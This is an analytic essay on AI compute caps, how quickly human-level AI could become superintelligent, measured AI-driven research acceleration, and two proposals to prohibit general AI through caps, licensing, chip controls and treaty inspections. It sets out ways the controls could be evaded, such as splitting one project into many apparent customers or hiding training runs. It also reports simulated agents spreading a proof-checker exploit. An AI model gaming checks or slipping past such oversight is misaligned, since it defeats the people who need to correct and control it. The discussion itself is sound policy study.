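A limit on the total computing power used to run AI would apply to any group of copies, because it covers all operations per second, whichever models perform them. Aguirre proposes such a limit in *How to not build AGI*, starting at 10^20 FLOP/s. Under this limit, a court would not have to decide whether a group of human-level systems counts as a superintelligence.

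To see what a limit of this kind does, take a model with a trillion weights. A copy that writes 10 tokens per second needs

2 × 10^12 × 10 = 2×10^13 FLOP/s,

so a cap of 2×10^16 FLOP/s would allow 1,000 copies. The owner could instead run 100 copies at 100 tokens per second, or, if the chips allowed it, ten copies at 1,000. A cap on capacity limits the number of copies multiplied by their speed, and leaves the owner to choose between them. Aguirre's slow executive has most to fear from speed, so a regulator who took that argument seriously would want a separate speed limit for each copy.

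The cap would also become less restrictive as methods improve, just as a fixed cap on training would. If efficiency tripled each year, a cap that allowed 1,000 copies would allow 243,000 after five years, unless the regulator kept lowering it.

The hardest problem is that ordinary business also needs enormous computing capacity. A data centre needs the same computing power to run a million copies for separate customers as to run a million copies on a single project, so a cap low enough to prevent the project would also shut down the customer service. To allow one and forbid the other, inspectors would have to find out whether the copies were working together, for instance by measuring how much data passed between them. But an owner could disguise one large project as thousands of small customers.

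## How long the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would take

Forecasts of the time between human-level AI and superintelligence range from a few months to decades. They differ partly because they measure from different starting points: AI that matches a typical person, AI that can replace a company's AI researchers, or AI that matches top experts in every field. Progress may also be much faster by the time AI reaches the last of these levels.

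### What forecasters expect

In December 2025 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, updated a model that divides the route to superintelligence into milestones. The first is an automated coder, which could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. Next is a superhuman AI researcher, which could replace the company's human researchers too. The third is a superintelligent AI researcher, whose lead over the company's best human researcher is twice that person's lead over the median researcher. After that come top-expert-level AI and finally superintelligence, which in this model beats the best humans by twice the margin between them and the median professional.

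The model has three stages. First, AI takes over coding, until the company's progress is limited by computing power for experiments rather than by a shortage of programmers. Next, AI takes over "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the last stage, AI does all the research, and the outcome depends on whether its taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. If it does, each doubling of capability can take less time than the one before. Simulations of this stage range from superintelligence within months to a speedup that fades, leaving the company to wait for more chips.

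In the default path of the same group's AI 2040 scenario, where governments do not intervene, superintelligence arrives only two months after top-expert-level AI. Those two months cover just the last stage of development, when AI would already be doing the research.

In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated that once AI had fully automated AI research, there was about a 60% chance of more than three years' worth of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth.

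### The arithmetic of a software explosion

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating pace without needing more hardware. Whether one happens depends largely on r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Software doubles when better methods let the same chips do twice as much AI work. Cumulative research effort is all the research ever done on AI software. Measuring effort this way accounts for diminishing returns, because each doubling of the total takes more work than the last.

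Suppose AI does all the research on fixed hardware. To double the software, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the AI researchers are themselves software. After a doubling, the same chips do twice as much research per day. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

times as long as the last. If r is above 1, that factor is below 1 and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows down. The table shows the total time when the first doubling takes four months.

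| r | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 months | 13 months | 14 months |
| 1.2 | 16 months | 25 months | 33 months |
| 1 | 20 months | 40 months | 80 months |
| 0.7 | 3.3 years | 18 years | about 365 years |

A first doubling of four months is close to the recent pace. Software efficiency doubles every 4.6 months if it grows sixfold each year, and every 7.6 months if it grows threefold.

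Nobody knows how many doublings separate human-level AI from superintelligence, because nobody has a reliable way to convert efficiency into general ability. Ten doublings are a 1,024-fold gain, or about four to six years of algorithmic progress at those rates, but the step might require far fewer or far more. This uncertainty matters little if r is well above 1, since the later doublings take almost no time. If r is 0.7, the number of doublings determines whether the step takes a few years or several centuries.

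The table also shows how a two-month gap could arise. At r = 2, the first five doublings take 11 months and the next five take two. If AI reached the level of top experts after the first five, superintelligence would follow about two months later, though the whole process would have taken more than a year. At r = 1.2, the second five doublings would take nine months.

Published estimates of r don't settle which row applies. Davidson and Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, puts the equivalent figure for the chess program Stockfish at about 0.8. The number is hard to estimate for AI itself because AI companies have added researchers and chips at the same time, which makes it difficult to tell which produced the gains.

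The formula also cannot hold for long when r is high. At r = 2, the tenth doubling would take about five days, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 14 months. No company can train and test a large model in five days, so some other limit would slow progress before then.

### Four routes, and how hardware changes the answer

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al.) treats this kind of recursive improvement as one of four routes to superintelligence. The others are scaling up models and data, finding new paradigms, and forming collectives of many AI agents, which may require little more than copying the agents and running them faster. AI companies can pursue all four at once, and progress on one can speed up the others.

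Even if r is low, scaling could make the step short. The 18-year figure in the table applies only if nobody adds chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute has grown tenfold a year. If that continued, a 1,024-fold gain would take about three years, even without a software explosion. For the gap to last decades, hardware growth would also have to slow, or superintelligence would have to require far more than a thousandfold gain.

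New paradigms are the hardest route to superintelligence to forecast. Genewein and colleagues expect them to emerge mainly in response to current methods reaching a ceiling. A long plateau just above human level would be weak evidence that the danger had passed, because companies would by then be putting most of their effort into finding a replacement for those methods.

Recursive improvement can take forms other than AI rewriting its own code. Genewein and colleagues describe a second form that works through data. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without any change to its design. It searched for better moves than its network would have chosen without searching, trained the network on what it found, and then searched again with the improved network. A language model could similarly reason at length about hard problems, and its developer could train the next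 model on the best answers. In a third form, a group of agents specialises, which frees resources that the group can reinvest in further specialists.

Genewein and colleagues give no dates for the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. They think recursive improvement could stall fairly quickly, lead to an intelligence explosion, or do anything in between.

### When improvement feeds itself

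The r model assumes that every gain goes straight back into research. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, drops that assumption and models the whole system that produces new AI, including its human researchers. One quantity, a, measures how much a small improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research. Another, χ, is the share of that gain that survives testing, review and integration to reach the next system. The last, σ, measures how quickly further progress gets harder. Together they give a reproduction number,

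R = χa / σ,

which works much like the one epidemiologists use. When R is above 1, a small gain leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. When it is below 1, the effect dies away.

The r model is the special case in which a = 1, χ = 1 and σ = 1/r, so R equals r. If r is 1.2 but only 70% of each gain gets through, R is 0.84 and there is no explosion. Slow human review or a shortage of machines for testing could cause that kind of loss.

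The formula doesn't tie the threshold to human level, so R could pass 1 while AI is still below human level in many respects, or only long after AI has reached that level. In the simplest version of the model, spending more money speeds up progress without changing R, so rapid progress does not prove that improvement has become self-amplifying. An R slightly above 1 would also be hard to notice at first. If a legislature set the limit at human level, self-amplifying improvement could start before AI reached it.

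In Burtsev's model, the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence shrinks most if development cycles are short and R stays above 1 for most of the way. A small gain cannot grow by more than a factor of R per cycle, however much research a company does. If R is 1.2 and building the next system takes six months, a gain takes nearly two years to double. With one-month cycles, it takes less than four months.

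R can also fall between human-level AI and superintelligence. Burtsev illustrates this with a scale from today's AI at 0 to the limit of current methods at 1, with AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. With his settings, σ rises from 4 to 10 between AGI and superintelligence. If R were 2 at human level and a and χ stayed the same, R would drop below 1 before AI reached superintelligence. Without feedback, the same settings make the step from AGI to superintelligence take three times as long as the step from today's AI to AGI. Burtsev picked the numbers to show how the model behaves, and a major discovery could move the limit.

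Companies also learn from one another. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 on their own, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's work through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. R for the pair is then 1.1, but a regulator who examined either company alone would conclude that its progress was not self-amplifying.

### The case for a long gap

People who expect a gap of many years usually point to limited computing power. AI researchers learn mostly from experiments, which run on the same chips as the AI systems that would replace human researchers. If a company's hardware can support 100 large experiments at a time, a million artificial researchers will still have only 100 to share. They can run smaller tests, but a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and testing at full scale gets more expensive as models grow.

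In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the safety organisation Redwood Research, the author guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall pace of AI progress. The author takes the AI Futures Project's model to imply about eight times. Anthropic's own statements suggest nearer 40, which the author considers much too high.

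Even the lowest of these figures would change the table substantially. If five times the labour gave twice the progress at every scale, doubling the software would raise the pace of research by only about 35%, and the doublings would get shorter only if r were above 2.3. At r = 2, ten doublings would take just over four years instead of 13 months, and at r = 1.2, about 16 years instead of two.

That calculation probably exaggerates the obstacle, because it leaves out that more efficient software also lets a company run more experiments on the same chips. Better researchers would also waste fewer experiments, though how many fewer is disputed. If one experiment in ten now yields something useful, choosing perfectly among the same ideas could improve the yield tenfold at most. An AI that came up with better ideas could gain more than that.

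Diminishing returns are the next obstacle. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors that keeping Moore's law going takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If AI research follows the same pattern, a growing workforce may achieve only steady progress. They reply that AI companies can expand an artificial workforce much faster than universities can train people. A company might run 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by moving chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. But this would meet only the need for more thinking, because the extra researchers would still have to share the machines for experiments.

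The need for real-world data may be harder to get around. Superintelligence in the usual sense would have to be good at designing drugs and running factories as well as mathematics. An AI system can practise mathematics against a proof checker millions of times a day, but it would have to wait for the results of a drug trial. Better chips also need factories, so hardware research can't speed up as much as software research.

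*From AGI to ASI* describes a deeper version of this limit, called the abstraction barrier, which its co-author Alexander Lerchner has argued for. Current models learn from concepts that people have already worked out. The report considers it highly improbable that a model trained on just as much text, but only on the science known before Newton, would arrive at general relativity. If AI has to draw new concepts from raw observation and check them against nature, its progress may depend on how fast physical experiments can be run. Even so, the report allows that a large group of such systems could become superintelligent together.

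Training also needs a way to tell good work from bad, and people cannot easily grade answers that are beyond them. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference at which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group, though some agents objected. A self-improving system trained on scores like these would get better at exploiting the checker without getting better at mathematics.

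These obstacles slow some abilities much more than others. Mathematics, programming and AI research depend least on the physical world, so an AI system could become vastly superhuman at them years before it was superhuman at everything. AI that people could not control might therefore come soon after human-level AI, even if superintelligence, as most people define it, took much longer.

The shortage of computing power also matters less than it seems, because AI companies have recently made most of their gains without much larger training runs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. But he also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so a shortage could still slow the search for better methods.

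### What AI companies have measured

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work that Claude led. The estimate, one of several indicators the paper proposes, relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. These models may overrate another version's contribution or share its blind spots, so the rise is probably more informative than the exact level.

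The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure how much faster all the work gets done. If the 26% took no time and nothing else changed, the work would finish 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if checking Claude's work takes up much of the time saved. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic.

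The Next Web also describes an experiment on research taste, in which Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of the next step with the human researcher's. Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. AI systems improved even faster at reproducing other people's research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that they succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published papers' results from their code and data, and had saturated it fifteen months later. Choosing what to study next is closer to what the third stage of the AI Futures Project's model requires, but there is less evidence of progress on it.

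The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

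The estimate draws on a combined index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

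Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers go faster. The gains were also measured on well-specified tasks, and may not carry over to work where success is harder to define.

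AI progress has sped up before without much help from AI systems doing research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration of about 90% to April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A single change of method can therefore nearly double the pace for a while. Burtsev's warning about fast progress also applies to METR's result, which shows that AI is probably speeding up AI research but not whether each gain is leading to a larger one.

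METR's finding still counts against the strongest claims about bottlenecks. Progress would not have doubled if a shortage of chips or human attention had already cancelled out most of the benefit of AI labour. Lorica reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But the measured speed is well short of what the AI 2040 default path needs. Even at twice the pace of sixfold a year, software would take a little over two months to double once. A two-month step to superintelligence would need much faster progress than that, unless top-expert-level AI and superintelligence are less than one doubling apart.

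A gap of a few years between human-level AI and superintelligence is easier to defend on present evidence than a gap of two months or several decades. A two-month gap would require AI progress to accelerate much more, though automating the rest of AI research could cause that. A gap of several decades would require both software and hardware progress to slow sharply, and so far software progress has sped up.

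### How much time there would be to react

METR's work also shows how long it can take to find out how capable a company's models are. Its staff were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with the company that these models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. That judgment came almost four months after the date it concerned, even though Anthropic had invited the evaluators in and they had unusually good access.

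On the AI 2040 default path, if a review of that length began when AI reached the level of top experts, superintelligence would arrive before the review ended. A government would therefore have to stop development some distance below that level, or have inspectors and the power to shut down training in place before AI reached it. If an earlier pause had left chips idle, the step to superintelligence would take even less time.

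Kaplan writes that, given the uncertainties about alignment, recursive self-improvement without human oversight must be avoided. If the step from human-level AI to superintelligence took several years, people could provide that oversight in roughly the usual way. Inspectors could test each new model before the company built its successor, and a court or legislature could correct a badly written limit. If a doubling came every few days, most decisions about the next system would have to be made before anyone understood the current one.

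## Two proposals to prohibit general AI outright

If the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take only months, governments could decide to stop before AI reaches human level. Two detailed plans take roughly this approach. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would bar companies from building autonomous systems that match top experts at nearly everything, and would steer them towards powerful tools instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, is stricter. It presents a draft treaty that would immediately halt progress in general-purpose AI.

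### Why AI might not stay at human level

Aguirre concedes that people could perhaps manage AI at the level of a typical person, or even an expert. The world already contains many clever people with plans of their own, and institutions more or less keep them in check. But he doesn't think AI would stay at that level. Developers compete for profit and power, so each has a reason to go a little further than the last. Their customers compete too, so a general whose enemy uses better AI, or a chief executive whose rivals do, has to upgrade or risk losing. Most importantly, in Aguirre's view, AGI could design better versions of itself.

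Aguirre thinks governments could keep AGI from becoming superintelligence if only a few parties had it and none of them felt pressure to race. He also grants that AGI could go well if developers built it carefully, under an agreement among many parties, and something kept it from improving without limit. He thinks present conditions rule this out. His disagreement with people who would pause at a higher level is partly political, since they think the United States and China could create the necessary conditions in time.

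### Three properties instead of one level

Aguirre finds "human-level" too vague a term for regulation, so he defines AGI by three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out tasks with many steps, or take complex actions in the real world, without much human oversight. It is strong in generality if it can do a wide range of tasks, including some that nobody trained it for. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, and for a general system those tasks cover a broad range.

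"Full" AGI has all three properties and does roughly every intellectual task at least as well as a top expert, which no single person can do. The AI 2040 plan would pause at about this level, so Aguirre's prohibition would start at roughly the most capable systems that plan would allow. Aguirre would still allow general systems at the level of a typical person.

Systems that lack at least one of the three properties also stay legal, because Aguirre thinks the worst danger comes from the combination. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins far better than people can, but does nothing else. A self-driving car acts on its own, but only to drive. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, could discuss almost anything, but a person had to decide what to do with its answers. Each of these can do harm, but none could run a company or work around its overseers in ways they had not foreseen. The combination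 also lets a machine replace a worker completely, which Aguirre says is the main reason companies want it.

Aguirre calls the permitted systems Tool AI. They can still be dangerous, but he compares the danger to that of a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

### Aguirre's four instruments

The first instrument is an accounting system for computing power. Companies would have to report any model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and any system running at more than 10^18 FLOP/s, which is about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a widely used AI chip. For each output, the company would count every computation that could have affected it. If a large model wrote the training data for a small one, the large model's training would count towards the small one's total. This would close a loophole in which a developer trains a huge model and sells a compact copy.

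The second instrument is a pair of hard caps, which would limit the total computation behind any output to 10^27 FLOP and the speed of any system to 10^20 FLOP/s. Aguirre would enforce both partly through the chips. A chip could be designed to connect only to chips on an approved list, or to stop working unless a regulator regularly renewed its licence. Timing its replies to signed messages could also limit where it might be. A reply within a thousandth of a second would mean the chip is less than 150 kilometres away, because light could not make a longer round trip in that time. Since only a few companies make advanced AI chips, regulators would not have to inspect every user.

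A system that runs at the rate cap also uses up the total cap, in

10^27 / 10^20 = 10^7 seconds ≈ 116 days,

even if training it took no computation at all. If training took 10^26 FLOP, the system would have 104 days. The accounting rules stop tracing an output's history at any point where a person has made a significant change to the input, so new instructions would restart this clock, though the training would still count. The total cap therefore limits how long a very large system can work without substantial human input. That is a useful limit on autonomy, but a company could weaken it by having an employee rewrite the instructions every three months. The rules don't define how much change is "significant".

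The third instrument is liability. Developers of systems that are strong in all three properties would have to pay for any harm those systems cause, even if nobody was careless. Victims could recover the full amount from any of the companies involved, and executives could face personal liability for gross negligence. A "safe harbour" would exempt developers who show that their system is weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably safe, or uses little enough computing power. Aguirre expects most companies to avoid building AGI under these terms. Courts could apply new liability rules long before a government had set up a regulator.

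The fourth instrument is licensing, which depends on how many of the three properties a system has. A safety case is a developer's documented argument that the risk is below a set level.

| Type of system | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
| Strong in two | Registration | A safety case and independent audits |
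| Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety plan | A safety case that guarantees limited risk, human control and a permanent off switch |
| Above either cap | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The outright ban therefore covers only systems above the caps. Below them, a company could legally build full AGI if it could guarantee that people would stay in control. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* explains that a guarantee should state the probability of failure and justify that figure, ideally with a mathematical proof. Nobody can currently give such a guarantee for a general AI system, so for now the licence requirement works as a prohibition.

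Aguirre's proposal might prohibit more than he intended. He wrote in March 2025 that people already had AI that could compete with them and did not need to go further. But his test for autonomy also covers systems that someone could easily turn into agents. By late 2026 Claude was leading part of Anthropic's research under supervision, and it is general and expert in many fields. A regulator could reasonably decide that Claude is strong in all three properties, and Anthropic would then need a guarantee that nobody knows how to provide.

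### How well the caps hold up

When Aguirre proposed the cap of 10^27 FLOP, it was higher than the total for any existing system. It remains far above what many leading models need. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than a tenth of the cap. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports this. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous forum user, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

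The comparison is not exact, because Aguirre's accounting rules would also count any larger models that had helped to train these ones. But his safe harbour for small systems has a similar problem. Its threshold must be at least ten times lower than the caps, so it could be set as high as 10^26 FLOP and 10^19 FLOP/s. If regulators chose those figures, many of the 2026 Claude models could be exempt from strict liability regardless of their capabilities.

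Better methods would also weaken the cap every year. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate a fixed cap permits the equivalent of

6^2 = 36

times as much computing after two years. In the 21 months since Aguirre published the proposal, the cap would already have loosened about 23-fold. To keep its effect constant, a regulator would have to divide it by six every year. After two years it would be about 2.8×10^25 FLOP, which could be less than some of today's models took to train, and the regulator would have to decide whether to let people go on using them.

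Aguirre foresaw this. The chapter of *Keep the Future Human* on preventing AGI cites a study in which the computation needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for the most capable systems, he writes, "a computation limit would not be a useful one for very long". If the sixfold estimate is right, the cap would stop being useful much sooner. He proposes that an international agency lower the caps as needed, and he accepts that governments may eventually have to regulate by risk or ability instead. They would then have to solve the problem of definition that the caps let them avoid. He defends the caps mainly as a way to gain time.

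The rate cap is harder to judge, because AI systems differ widely in how much computing power they need. The cap would allow five million copies of a trillion-weight model, each writing ten tokens per second, to work together. Even if long reasoning and inefficient hardware reduced that number fifty-fold, 100,000 would remain. But Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's early reasoning model o3 needed around 10^20 FLOP/s to solve a set of abstract puzzles as fast as a person, because it used so much computation on each one. By that estimate, the rate cap would allow only one AI working at human speed. As methods improve, systems like o3 need less computing power, so the cap allows more of them.

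### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI so far beyond people that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Under the draft, governments would assume that any unauthorised project above the treaty's training limits was an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove in advance that a particular project might produce it. An inspector would only have to measure the computing power the project used.

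The draft would ban any new training run above 10^24 FLOP. That is a thousandth of Aguirre's cap and slightly less than the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of the time. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its code, give inspectors access to its data, and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, so hobbyists are unlikely to cross that threshold by accident.

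People could keep using existing models. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models already exceeded the 10^24 FLOP limit, and governments could not recall the many whose developers had published the weights. The treaty would instead limit further training of an existing model to 10^23 FLOP. It could also exempt activities that its technical body judged safe, such as work on self-driving cars or medical technology.

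To verify this, each country would have 120 days to move every group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into a registered facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would check that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. They could measure power use, rerun samples of the declared work, or require slow cables between chips, since training needs chips to exchange much more data than running a model does. If the inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Other inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards.

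The United States and China would run the system together, and other countries would have to join or lose access to AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. If a state still tried to build superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project.

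Either of the two governments could veto a decision. The head of the technical body could tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments agreed to keep it. If methods improved despite the treaty, one government could keep the limits too high by vetoing a reduction.

### The argument for stopping early

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They would therefore stop development at a level they expect to be safe, with some margin for error, because nobody knows exactly where the danger begins.

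Stopping early also makes the rules simpler. If nobody has trained a dangerous model, governments only have to prevent training. Once one exists, they also have to control who runs it and for what purpose, which requires much more intrusive inspection. Waiting would also make inspection harder, because more chips would be in more places and some governments might have built secret data centres.

The argument depends heavily on how near the danger is. Suppose it begins at one of the next ten steps, each equally likely. The first step carries a 10% risk, but if the first five are safe, the risk of the sixth is 20%, because only five possibilities remain. In that case, a run of safe steps should make a government more cautious. But if the danger might be a hundred steps away, or might not exist, each safe step is also evidence for those possibilities and could reasonably make a government bolder.

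One objection is that the same argument would have justified stopping in 2023 or at almost any earlier time. Companies have since trained models with far more than 10^24 FLOP, and those models have led to better diagnoses and new mathematics. Scher and colleagues would answer that the stakes are different from those of other technologies. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, and note that regulators routinely act against risks hundreds of times less likely. Someone who thinks the next step carries a one-in-a-million risk will still want to take it. The stopping rule can't settle that disagreement, because the case for it depends on how large the risk is thought to be.

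The draft treaty would also be less effective now than when it was written. It was meant to halt AI development before AI could automate AI research, and Scher and colleagues warned that a delay could make it inadequate. Anthropic estimated that by August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research and development. If existing models can already automate much of this work, a limit on training would come too late to prevent that. The draft has no general limit on running existing models, but Aguirre's plan does. A treaty signed in 2027 would probably need such a limit too.

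People who would let AI advance a little further often hope that human-level AI could help solve the alignment problem. Scher and colleagues doubt that early AGI would be good enough to do this quickly, and more capable systems would be more dangerous to rely on. People would also need either AGI that was already aligned or a way to get honest work out of unaligned AGI.

Aguirre makes a similar point by imagining a fern that wants to control General Motors. The fern charms a first-grader, who writes instructions for a second-grader, and so on up to the chief executive. Aguirre thinks the company would end up serving the fern only to the extent that its leaders already cared about ferns. The analogy assumes that nobody along the chain can check whether the next person is faithful, but the two sides disagree about whether people could check each generation of AI.

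### The ban on research

Aguirre's plan doesn't restrict most research, so its caps become less effective as methods improve. Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by restricting research that would lead towards superintelligence or make their treaty impossible to verify. Without such a restriction, a training run within their limit of 10^24 FLOP could match a present-day run of 10^26 FLOP after about 2.6 years if methods became six times as efficient each year, or 4.2 years if they became three times as efficient.

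The limit on unregistered chips would fail sooner. If methods improve threefold a year, then after three years

16 / 3^3 ≈ 0.6,

so a single H100 could do what 16 can do now. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed for a given result about sevenfold on its own.

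They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that the ban could be narrow because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work. Governments could interview those people, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. The inspectors who read training code would also look for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. Governments already restrict some nuclear and chemical weapons research.

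The comparison with nuclear weapons offers little reassurance, since a bomb also requires uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can track. An improved training method may fit on a page. It may also be useful for permitted work, since a better way to train a drug-design system could help someone train a general one. The estimate of how many people could do the work also covers only human researchers. A treaty that allows existing models to stay in use would leave many organisations with AI systems that can write and test research code. Inspectors can't interview all of those systems, so they would have to examine what the models were doing on chips that the treaty permits.

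An authoritarian government could also use the restrictions' monitoring of researchers and data centres for other purposes. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence in the hands of a single company would be worse, because between one and ten people might control it. They also suggest safeguards such as international oversight and narrow legal powers. This is a good answer to people who would let companies keep racing, but it is less convincing to supporters of a higher limit, who also want to prevent superintelligence and might not need to monitor so many scientists to do it.

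### What people would give up

A halt would take away some of the benefits that make human-level AI attractive. Genewein and colleagues expect costs to fall fourfold each year, but better chips account for a factor of only about 1.5 in that yearly fall. If a research ban stopped every other improvement, a task that costs $1 billion in computing today would still cost about $17 million after ten years, instead of a little under $1,000. The actual loss would be smaller, because Scher and colleagues want a narrower ban and engineers could probably still make existing models somewhat cheaper to run. But many of the savings come from research that a ban would have to restrict.

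Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little under his plan. *Engineering the future* points out that people have barely begun to use the AI they already have, and that many of the best scientific systems are narrow. It argues that scientists with good tools could do much of what enthusiasts expect from AGI. Aguirre accepts that cures for some diseases would come later and calls this a real loss. But he argues that people who wait can still build AGI once they know how to do it safely, whereas a catastrophic mistake could be permanent.

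The asymmetry holds for humanity as a whole, but some people who are ill now would lose by waiting. Aguirre says that *almost* everyone would still benefit after a delay, and those who died during it would be the exceptions. Their number depends on how much AGI would speed up medicine, and even with AGI, trials in patients would still take years. Both plans could preserve some medical uses of current AI. For example, Microsoft's diagnosis system runs on existing models, which the treaty would allow, although Microsoft could not switch to much stronger ones later.

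### Tools that become agents

Another difficulty with Aguirre's plan is that his distinction between a tool and an agent may not hold once people use the system. If a passive system can answer any question as well as an expert, a user can write a short program that asks it what to do next, carries out the answer, reports the result and asks again. The program adds autonomy to a model that was already general and intelligent. Aguirre knows that this is easy, and gave a 90% chance that AI would reach human-level agency through a combination of known techniques.

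Aguirre's rules partly deal with this problem. A system counts as passive only if it would remain so after modest changes, and liability falls on the companies that build and host models, not on their users. A developer would therefore have good reason to look for such programs and block them. This could work for a model that runs only on the developer's servers, but it can't work once someone has published the weights, so Aguirre would give open models no exemption and would have regulators assume that users will remove any safeguard they can.

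Under this strict reading, very few models that are both general and expert would count as passive. Most would need the same guarantee as full AGI, and the permitted tools would mainly be narrow experts and weaker general assistants. Under a looser reading, people would turn many of the tools into agents. Aguirre thinks competition would push AGI past human level, and the same pressure would apply to his tools.

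### Whether a low line is easier to enforce

A lower limit on training is in some ways harder to police than a higher one, because breaking it takes fewer chips. The table uses Scher and colleagues' assumptions about H100s and their price in 2025.

| Size of training run | H100s needed to finish in a year | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (the treaty's limit) | 32 | $1 million |
| 10^26 FLOP (more than most 2026 Claude models) | 3,200 | $100 million |
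| 10^27 FLOP (Aguirre's cap) | 32,000 | $1 billion |

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Violations of Aguirre's cap would therefore be fairly easy to detect, but a secret training run just above the treaty's limit might go unnoticed.

backslashN worries about the middle row, arguing that such low figures are bad news for any agreement that depends on monitoring chips. In a reply on the same page, Vladimir Nesov points out that Kaplan's figure covers most Claude models but not necessarily the strongest. He also argues that a great deal depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities need. If they need several times 10^26 FLOP, a secret project would have to be so large that inspectors would have a good chance of finding it.

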